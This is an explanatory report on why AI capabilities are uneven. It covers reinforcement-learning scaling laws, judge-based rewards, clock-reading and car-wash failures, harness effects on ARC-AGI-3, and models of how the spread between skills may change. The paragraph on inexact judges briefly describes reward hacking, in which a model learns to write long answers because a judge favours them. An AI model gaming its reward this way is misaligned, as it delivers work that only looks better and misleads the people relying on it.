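Cheng and colleagues attribute these mixed results to a change in the strategies a model uses. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 answers per question each time. They used another AI model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used a method absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question.

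Their theory treats each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Suppose training on one problem raises the probability of using the first of two strategies from 10% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by 81. Under the theory, the same training multiplies the odds of using that strategy on another problem by 81^c, where c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation. If c is 0.5, the odds rise ninefold, so a model that used the first strategy 10% of the time on the second problem now uses it 50% of the time. Assuming the model carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate on the second problem rises from 10% to 50% if that problem requires the first strategy, and falls from 90% to 50% if it requires the other.

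A developer therefore can't predict from overlap alone whether training will help, because the same overlap can produce transfer or forgetting. The theory is consistent with the mixed results, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlap between real tasks and use it to predict which scores would rise.

A shift in strategies can also raise a model's usual score while leaving it unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers study this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 16% to 33% but lowered its Pass@1024 from 90% to 83%. The fall came from two questions, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 4% to 10% and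 Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that reinforcement learning changed Pass@16 little in larger models, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise it further.

### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

Scaling laws for this stage usually relate compute to a score or reward instead of a loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues proposed an S-shaped law in 2025, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

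R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Other researchers use a log-linear law, and Meta reported gains of this form in training its Muse Spark model:

R(C) = R₀ + k × log(C / C_ref)

Under this law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The constant k sets the size of the gain, and C_ref is the compute at which the predicted score equals R₀. The predicted score rises without limit, so the law must fail before a score reaches 100%.

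Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to their Qwen runs. For the model trained on mathematics and code, the fitted constants give these predictions for AIME 2024:

| Compute in GPU-hours | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,660 | 38% | 37% |
| 8,300 | 46% | 52% |
| 83,000 | 47% | 74% |

The two laws' predictions hardly differ at first, but they are 27 points apart at 83,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). The log-linear law's prediction would pass 100% at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues show that both laws can approximate the same underlying shift in strategies over a limited range of compute. A good fit to a short run therefore can't establish which law will hold in a longer one.

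They tested the predictions by extending both runs from 200 to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. Neither law was better overall. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off on several benchmarks, as the S-shaped law predicts.

Extrapolation predicted mathematics scores well but was less reliable for coding and planning. In the data used for fitting, the S-shaped law had already explained less of the variation over training in coding and planning scores (86% to 93%) than in mathematics scores (94% to 99%). Coding was harder to predict even for the run that included programming problems. Khatri and colleagues had tested their law only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their results provide little evidence about scores in other domains.

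An early plateau in reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a permanent weakness, because the ceilings estimated with the S-shaped law depend on the training data and can also depend on how researchers measure compute. Adding programming problems raised the estimated ceiling on AIME 2024 from 36% to 47%. The estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench for the same run was 49% when researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they measured it in training steps. If each task had its own fixed ceiling, the law would imply that gaps between tasks persist even with more reinforcement learning.

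### Rewards without an exact check

Karpathy thinks almost any task can be made checkable to some extent. For writing, he suggests using a council of language models as judges. Developers can also give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A rubric for medical advice might award points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and for telling the patient when to seek help. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the points become the reward. Another option is a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is.

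Some leading systems already use such methods. The 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reports that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. The developers of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, had AI models create whole training environments, including the tools, tasks and rubrics. Creating environments this way could make it much cheaper to extend reinforcement learning to neglected kinds of work.

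An inexact judge weakens the reward. With an exact check, a good answer always earns 1 and a bad one 0. If a judge is right 80% of the time, good answers earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6. If the errors are random, the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing. Consistent errors are worse, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly rewards. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, the model will learn to write long ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it was among the main concerns of the people Barber and Denain interviewed.

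Judging attempts also uses compute that could go to training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute used in reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating the attempts. Generating a token and then learning from it takes roughly eight operations per parameter. A judge of the same size that only reads the attempt adds two more, an increase of a quarter, and five such judges would more than double the total. A program that compares two numbers uses almost no compute, so the same budget would still allow more training on mathematics than on tasks that need a judge.

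Better judges will not necessarily make a model's abilities more even. The Olympiad result, for instance, came from using them to improve mathematics, which was already a strong subject. Neither Karpathy nor the Epoch AI article measures whether judges and rubrics help weak skills catch up. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model with the same total compute, one with exact checks only and one with rubrics as well, and compare them on both checkable and open-ended tasks. People would have to grade the open-ended answers, because a model trained on a particular judge's scores would probably score well with that judge even if its work had not improved.

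## Other explanations, tested against today's systems

The way developers divide training compute can explain only weaknesses in what the model has learned. A model may also fail because it receives the task in an unsuitable form, because it bases its answer on one striking detail in the question, or because the software around it discards information it needs. Some failures look odd mainly because people find the task easy.

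### The strongest models in autumn 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, also scores 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Its results on office work can be far lower. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a model has to investigate a client's records, find issues the client may have missed and prepare reliable tax work. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of a grading rubric. Astra passes 4.8% of the time, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model on the list, 10.8%. Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Because the pass mark is strict, the pass rate also doesn't show how much of the work a model got right. A low score is a sign of jaggedness only if tax professionals do much better under the same rule.

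The 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, includes some human scores, mostly beside results for models from 2025. R&D World quotes these:

| Test | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 93% | 81.2% (experts) |
| PaperArena (research work) | 38.8% | 83.5% (PhD-level experts) |
| ClockBench (reading analogue clocks) | 50.1% | 90.1% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* pairs the clock result with a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points.

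### Do clocks and car washes still defeat new models?

Models read clocks better than they used to. In ClockBench's first results, in 2025, people were off by a median of 3 minutes and the best model by an hour, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Evidence on newer models is indirect. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) built a system that draws clocks showing a requested time, and checked the pictures with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small network trained only to read clocks.

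On 960 clock pictures of times other than quarter hours, the small network's reading matched the requested time in 77.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.6 and 46.7% for Claude Opus 5. A reading is unlikely to match the request by accident, so GPT-5.6 probably misread at least 27% of these clocks and Claude Opus 5 at least 31%. On quarter hours, which are easier to guess, GPT-5.6 came within 6 points of the small network. The failure therefore persisted after the 2025 models, at least through the generation just before Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

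The car-wash question, which spread online in February 2026, is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that when the software company Opper asked each model once, 42 of the 53 answered "walk". When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five answered "drive" every time, and 33 never answered "drive".

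Answers in later polls vary. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another Opper poll, GPT-5.5 answered "walk" and Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive". GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten times in the original test, answered "drive" in a third poll. A single answer is weak evidence about any of these models, and a developer may have trained a newer model on the question after it became famous.

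*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of that problem by using new questions of the same kind. It tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose the sensible action in 47% of its answers. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The ten did not include Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is still unclear whether the newest models make these mistakes.

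### Architecture and input format

Another explanation is that some tasks are hard for a model because of how its input is encoded, and extra training has to work around that. A language model receives text as tokens, so it does not receive the letters of "strawberry" one by one. A vision model turns a picture into a list of numbers that may not preserve the exact angle of a clock hand.

The best controlled evidence concerns drawing clocks, not reading them. Güzelant and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator, and tried four ways of telling it the time. The ranges cover the three automatic readers:

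| How the generator receives the time | Pictures with both hands within 6° |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 0.4–0.9% |
| More carefully worded prompt | 0.3–0.8% |
| Text prompt, after extra training on clocks | 0.2–0.7% |
| New tokens that encode the angles, after extra training | 63–78% |

The new tokens carry the sine and cosine of each hand's angle. Feeding in the angle as a plain number gave an accuracy of only 0.2% by GPT-5.6's reading, compared with 71.8% for the sine and cosine. The numbers 359 and 1 are far apart, although hands at those angles point in nearly the same direction. Using sines and cosines avoids this problem because their values are close for the two angles.

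Supporters of the allocation view can point to skewed training data, since advertisers like to photograph clocks at ten past ten. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock photographs. But Güzelant and colleagues gave the generator extra training on 10,406 pictures that covered nearly every minute of the dial, with fewer at 10:10 than at an average minute. These balanced examples did not help as long as the generator received the time as text.

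The experiment does not fully separate format from training. The successful version also received guidance during training about which part of the picture each token should affect, and without that guidance accuracy fell to between 9% and 24%. More ordinary training might also have worked. The small clock-reading network suggests that the task needs little compute when a network is trained specifically for it, which favours the allocation view. But that network also has a different design from a language model, so the comparison changes both the training and the design.

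Reasoning for longer does not seem to make up for poor input. In an older copy of ClockBench's leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, and its high-reasoning version scored 11.1%. If the position of the clock hands is already blurred when the reasoning starts, reasoning should not help. The blurring would not explain why the reasoning versions do worse, which may be due to their different training.

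### Cues that override what the model knows

Nearly every model that fails the car-wash question can explain that washing a car requires the car. According to the cue explanation, the short distance triggers the answer "walk" before that knowledge has much effect.

Li and colleagues measured this in seven models whose parameters anyone can download. They asked about distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to a car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, and recorded

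s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive s means the model favours walking. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lay between 2 and 10 units lower. The need to bring the car shifted the models towards driving but did not override the effect of distance. If it had, s would have been negative for the car wash at every distance. Six of the models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

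The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually gave the right answer, but for a poor reason. It only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9). Changing the destination to a car wash lowered its curve by about 2.5, enough to bring s to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving.

A correct answer can therefore hide the same weakness. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in one fact, such as whether the user has to move a couch or a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the hidden requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% and 31% of the time, and people 96% and 10%. The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers used the same people's judgements to choose which questions to keep.

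*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the knowledge is present in the models. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, pointed out the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but carried on anyway in 44%. When asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, models could often supply it. The researchers had kept the requests that made a strong model fail, so the scores do not show how often such failures occur in normal use.

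The two groups disagree about how much prompting helps. Wu and colleagues report that a better prompt closes much of the gap. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and in only one of the 12 combinations did the prompt reliably improve the model's ability to identify when the requirement applied. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the rate at which it identified requirements that weren't there by 5 points, and did not improve its results on questions where they were. Li and colleagues' paired test is more trustworthy because every request in Wu and colleagues' test contains a trap, so a prompt that merely made a model more likely to answer as if there were a trap would raise its score.

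The cue explanation and the allocation view fit together fairly easily. *BrainBench* (2026), a test on which models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, attributes the error to frequency, because walking is sensible in most text about a nearby destination. Following the cue would then be a common skill that training reinforced far more often than the rare exception. The allocation view adds a reason why this cue is strong, but predicting which exceptions a model will miss would require counts of such examples in the training data, and nobody has published them for these models.

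### The same model in different software

ARC-AGI-3 provides a much cleaner test because it compares the same model under two harnesses. A harness is the program that shows the model each position in an unfamiliar game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with both. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long to fit. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both headline scores on 3 September.

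| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter is at least 36 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less. Astra's parameters were the same in both setups, so the allocation of training compute can't explain the difference. Someone who saw only the Standard score might have concluded that Astra's training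 had neglected this kind of game.

OpenAI had explained the mechanism about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced only a sixth as much output.

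The effects of architecture and software are also hard to separate here. A model's parameters do not change while it plays, so it has to keep anything it learns about a game as text. This limitation comes from the network's design, but ordinary software largely made up for it.

Training still matters in two ways. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so they have had less practice with the conditions in the Standard harness. Training them to keep good notes might therefore have narrowed the gap. The newer model, Astra, also scored much higher than Sol in similar software. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning kept, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 98.6% on a separate, semi-private set. The second comparison is rough because the games differ, but changing the model raised the score by some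 55 to 60 points, while changing the software raised it by 25 to 36 points at maximum effort. OpenAI has not published what in Astra's training produced the improvement.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, completed every level with the company's own harness. This is a vendor's result for its own product, but if independent testers confirm it, software would account for nearly all of that model's shortfall.

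Some failures come from a missing tool. R&D World describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. No amount of training would have let it measure the time without one, although training could have taught it to tell the user that it couldn't.

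Even instructions written for another purpose can affect a model's answer. One interview-practice product adds a role, a method of reasoning and details about the user to each question. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the product answered "drive" to the car-wash question, while every model its developers tested outside the product answered "walk".

### The human yardstick

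Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". If Moravec was right that evolution made seeing feel effortless, some AI failures surprise people mainly because people underestimate how hard the task is. Children have to be taught to read a clock, for example, but the skill relies on an ability to judge angles that they already have.

People are also less reliable than the comparisons often imply. When Opper put the car-wash question to 10,000 people through a polling company, 71.5% said drive, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. On ARC-AGI-3, people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. The scores compare the number of moves with a human baseline, which ARC Prize defines as the median among players who finished the level, so anyone who gave up is excluded.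 Astra, at maximum effort in the adapter, beat this baseline on 96% of levels.

The comparison also depends on which tools people and models can use. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could write and execute code, and in a maze game with guards it wrote programs to find routes, fight and predict patrols. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad. Morris and colleagues base their baseline on unaided people and the bare model, and treat the complete system as a separate thing to measure.

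Measuring models against a different standard can change which failures look surprising, but not the models' answers, so it can't explain why two models differ on the same task. Halfbuilt (2026), a blog that relays figures from the AI Index, reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on clock reading and a Claude model scored 8.9%. Both were tested on the same clocks and compared with the same human results, so the gap must come from the models or the software around them.

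### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most informative experiments change one thing and hold the others fixed:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a repair would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tools or harness | The model's parameters | The model already had most of the skill |
| A little training on the task | Network design, input format and software | Training can fix the failure, whatever caused it |
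| Input format or network design | Training data and compute | The old design made the skill hard to learn |

The first experiment is cheap, and outsiders can run it on closed models, so it should be run before the others. If it works, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, there is little reason to attribute that part of the gap to missing training. If it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

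Improvement from training is much harder to interpret. *Chronological Blindness* (2026) tested whether a model with 7 billion parameters could judge time from pictures. The model scored 0.189, compared with 0.710 for people. After two passes through 151 training examples, its score rose to 0.429. Prompting the original model to attend to signs of time raised its score to 0.464, which is roughly equivalent given that the test had only 49 questions. The improvement from training is therefore not clear evidence that the model's original training had neglected this skill. The extra training may mostly have taught the model to use something it could already do, or to answer in the expected form.

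Training can compensate for a cause of failure without removing it. A model that never sees separate letters can memorise how each token is spelled and then count letters correctly. The input format made this task hard and extra training data got around it, but the same format will still cause trouble on other tasks for which nobody has prepared examples. A repair may also work only on the questions used in training. A model trained on the car-wash question could learn to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up. Asking it how it would go there to buy a gift card, which doesn't require bringing the car, would test for this.

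Ordinary training on 10,406 clock pictures did not fix the image generator, but a million might have. To find out whether the input format or the amount of training was the limit, researchers would need to train copies of one model on increasing numbers of examples, some in the old format and some in a new one, and give control copies the same amount of training on something unrelated. If both formats eventually led to the same accuracy, the old one had only required more examples. If accuracy with the old format levelled off well below accuracy with the new one, however many examples the model saw, the format would be the limit. For clock reading, the new examples should include unfamiliar clock faces and times, and the researchers should test every copy with and without tools for measuring angles.

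## What scaling models predict about the future spread

Scaling models all predict that more training reduces an AI model's errors. Their predictions differ on whether weak skills catch up with strong ones, partly because they describe learning differently and partly because they weight tasks differently. The same improvement can shrink the spread if every use of the AI model is weighted equally, but widen it if every skill is weighted equally.

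### Gaps between known points

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI model knows the right answer at certain points, which are scattered at random with density λ, the average number per unit of length. Between two known points it has to interpolate. The right answers drift along the line like a random walk, so the expected squared error at a task is

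error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the one on the right) / length of the gap

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

The average gap is 1/λ long. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line. The gap around such a task averages 2/λ, so the expected error is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ).

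Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4 metres, but 80% of the crossing is still on the long spans.

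With randomly scattered points, too, doubling their density λ halves the average gap, the standard deviation of the gaps and the expected error. No task gets worse, because a new point never moves the nearest known answer farther away. But the standard deviation of the gaps always equals their average, so relative unevenness doesn't change as λ grows. Gans thinks this helps explain why models still fail in surprising ways as their benchmark scores rise.

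His model is more encouraging for a user with a fixed tolerance for error. Suppose the user can accept gaps of up to 2 units. The share of tasks that fall in longer gaps is (1 + 2λ) × e^(−2λ), which is 41% when the density λ is 1, 9% when it is 2 and 0.3% when it is 4. As the density rises from 1 to 4, the expected error falls to a quarter of its initial value, while the share of tasks in these longer gaps falls by a factor of more than 100. Failures can therefore become very rare even if relative unevenness stays the same.

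These results assume the density of known points is the same everywhere. Gans notes that if it varies, some regions stay hard even at large scale. Suppose one region has 9 known points per unit and another of the same size has 1. Their expected errors are 0.037 and 0.333. Doubling both densities halves both errors, so the sparse region's error is still nine times as large. Doubling takes 10 new points per unit across the two regions. Adding 8 per unit to the sparse region alone would make the errors equal.

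This is an allocation problem, but Gans does not estimate how much compute a new point requires. In his model, λ stands for anything that improves coverage, including parameters, data and retrieval. Points in the sparse region may require far more compute. He does distinguish adding points from spacing them better. Moving the pylons so that every span was 5 metres would lower the experienced average from 6.8 to 5 metres without adding any, provided the builder knew where the long spans were.

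### Common skills and rare ones

In the quantization model, the skills a language model lacks are always the rarest ones, so its gaps are not random. With α = 0.4, about 32% of predictions depend on a skill the language model lacks when it has learned 10 skills, 13% when it has learned 100, and 5% when it has learned 1,000.

We can turn these figures into a spread by scoring each prediction 1 if the model has the required skill and 0 otherwise. The average score, m, is the share of ones, and the variance is m(1 − m). The variance peaks at 0.25 when m is one half and falls as m rises further. With α = 0.4, m passes one half after the model learns only three skills, so the spread shrinks during almost all of training.

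Giving every skill equal weight reverses the trend. The table compares the two methods for a list of the 10,000 most common skills:

| Skills learned | Share of uses mastered | Variance, weighted by use | Share of the list mastered | Variance, every skill equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 0.22 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.11 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.09 |

The last column would keep rising until the model had learned 5,000 of the skills. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed also gives every task equal weight, so on a long list of skills it could rise for years while ordinary users ran into fewer failures. The 10,000th skill is needed in only about one prediction in 1.2 million, so lacking it hardly affects the average loss, though the skill may matter a lot to the few people who need it.

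The use-weighted spread may shrink very slowly. When α is 0.4, learning ten times as many skills takes about 25 times as many training steps and removes 60% of the remaining failures. The exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia language models, 0.083, implies much slower progress. The model would need about 2,400 skills to cover half of all uses. With a million skills it would still fail on 30%, and the variance would be 0.21, not far below its maximum. This case is pessimistic because the measured exponent may understate α. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the trend more clearly than its speed.

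### Time horizons that grow at different speeds

Developers and forecasters often track progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has found that horizons grow roughly exponentially. If two domains have doubling times of d₁ and d₂ months, the ratio between their horizons after t months is

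ratio = starting ratio × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂)

Suppose a model's horizon is 10 hours in one domain and 1 hour in another, and both double every 4 months. The weaker domain needs 3.3 doublings to reach 10 hours, so it stays about 13 months behind, and the ratio between the two horizons stays at 10. If the weaker domain's horizon instead doubles every 8 months, the horizons after two years are 640 hours and 8 hours, and the ratio has grown to 80. The weaker domain catches up only if its horizon grows faster, and even with a doubling time of 3 months, that would take 40 months.

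The difference a user notices depends on the length of the tasks. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon typically raises the log-odds of success on a given task by about 0.6. Applied to the example, that gives these success rates, with the stronger domain first:

| | Horizons | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 and 1 hours | 88% and 50% | 12% and 2% |
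| After two years, both doubling every 4 months | 640 and 64 hours | 99.6% and 97% | 83% and 40% |
| After two years, the weaker doubling every 8 months | 640 and 8 hours | 99.6% and 86% | 83% and 10% |

By the last row, the ratio between the horizons has grown eightfold, but the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 14. On 100-hour tasks, the gap has grown from 10 points to 73. The model's performance will therefore seem more even over time to someone who keeps giving it the same short jobs, and less even to someone who moves on to longer ones.

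### Measured horizons by domain

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It reused published scores from nine benchmarks and estimated how long people would need for the tasks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at about the same rate, which put this domain roughly two years behind.

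That resembles the first scenario above, in which the ratio stays constant. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or 23 months at four months per doubling. Tesla's self-driving software looks more like the second scenario. Its horizon was growing by about 0.6 doublings a year, so the ratio of a horizon that doubled every four months to Tesla's would grow more than fivefold each year.

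METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample can't settle whether weak domains catch up, because computer use was the only domain with a short time horizon. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures on it to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one faulty component holds back a whole domain, fixing it could produce a sudden jump that could not be predicted from doubling times.

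The estimates are also rough. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. For questions about videos, length barely predicted difficulty, so a time horizon had little meaning.

The choice of domains probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, as METR points out, which makes it easy to improve models' performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. These tests mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

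Models' time horizons (how long people would need for the tasks the models can complete) can differ greatly even within computer work. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* notes that people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40%. Yet models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

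All these levels are out of date, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in a year and a half. No comparison as broad appears to exist for the models of 2026. The growth rates matter more than the levels for the future spread. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for software tasks since 2019. In its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

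### Scores with a ceiling and measures without one

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains why accuracy and time horizon can differ so much in the gaps they show between models. It considers a measure that never falls as compute grows. If the measure has an upper limit, as accuracy does, two models with growing compute both approach that limit, and the gap between them eventually vanishes, however fast one budget outgrows the other. If the measure has no limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Time horizon grows much faster than that.

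Fogelson and colleagues compare developers, but the reasoning about ceilings also applies to one model's scores on two tasks, as long as both scores approach the same ceiling. If wrong answer keys limit one test to 95% while the other can reach 100%, a 5-point gap remains once both scores reach their ceilings.

A simple model connects the two kinds of measure. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task. The number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is then

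n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

If a model's error rate is 0.1% per step in one domain and 1% in another, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps without an error in the first and 69 in the second. Halving both error rates narrows the gap in accuracy per step from 0.9 to 0.45 percentage points. But the number of steps doubles in each domain, to about 1,386 and 138, so the ratio is still ten and the difference has doubled. Fogelson and colleagues use the scaling exponent from the Chinchilla study to estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute.

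If the error per step falls as a power law in compute, the horizon rises with the same exponent. The ratio between two domains' horizons therefore stays constant only if their exponents are equal, the same condition that governed the loss ratios in Held and colleagues' experiments. If compute alone drives both horizons, a domain whose horizon doubles every four months has twice the exponent of one whose horizon doubles every eight.

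Forecasting the spread from pretraining laws alone would leave out most of the measured growth in time horizons. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that effective training compute at the frontier, which counts better algorithms, grows about 14-fold a year, and it uses an exponent of 0.155 for loss. Under the step model, horizons would then grow by a factor of 14^0.155, or 1.5, each year and double every 20 months. METR measured a doubling time of about six and a half months on software tasks. Either errors on those tasks fall much faster than the average loss on text, or reinforcement learning, better software and longer reasoning have contributed a great deal.

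Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of measure with two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants it to be right each time. Success can't exceed 100%, so the differences this engineer sees will fade. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and the differences this engineer sees may never fade.

Gaps on a measure with a ceiling can also grow before they shrink. Fogelson and colleagues projected METR's trend for a frontier developer and a developer with a fixed budget. In their projection, the gap between the two developers' success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours first rose and then fell, while the gap in time horizon kept growing. They present these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

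### Convergence between developers

The original "meek models" argument is easy to mistake for a prediction that jaggedness will disappear. Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the meek developer's effective compute by about 3.9 a year, compared with 14 for the frontier developer. Both models follow the same scaling law:

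loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

With these figures, the gap in loss grows to 0.20 after about three years, because the frontier developer pulls ahead quickly. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, as both losses approach the floor of 1.7 and diminishing returns outweigh the frontier developer's exponentially growing advantage in spending.

This calculation does not compare one task with another. If two developers' models both score 95% in mathematics and 40% at reading clocks, the developers have converged completely, but each model still has a 55-point gap between the two tasks.

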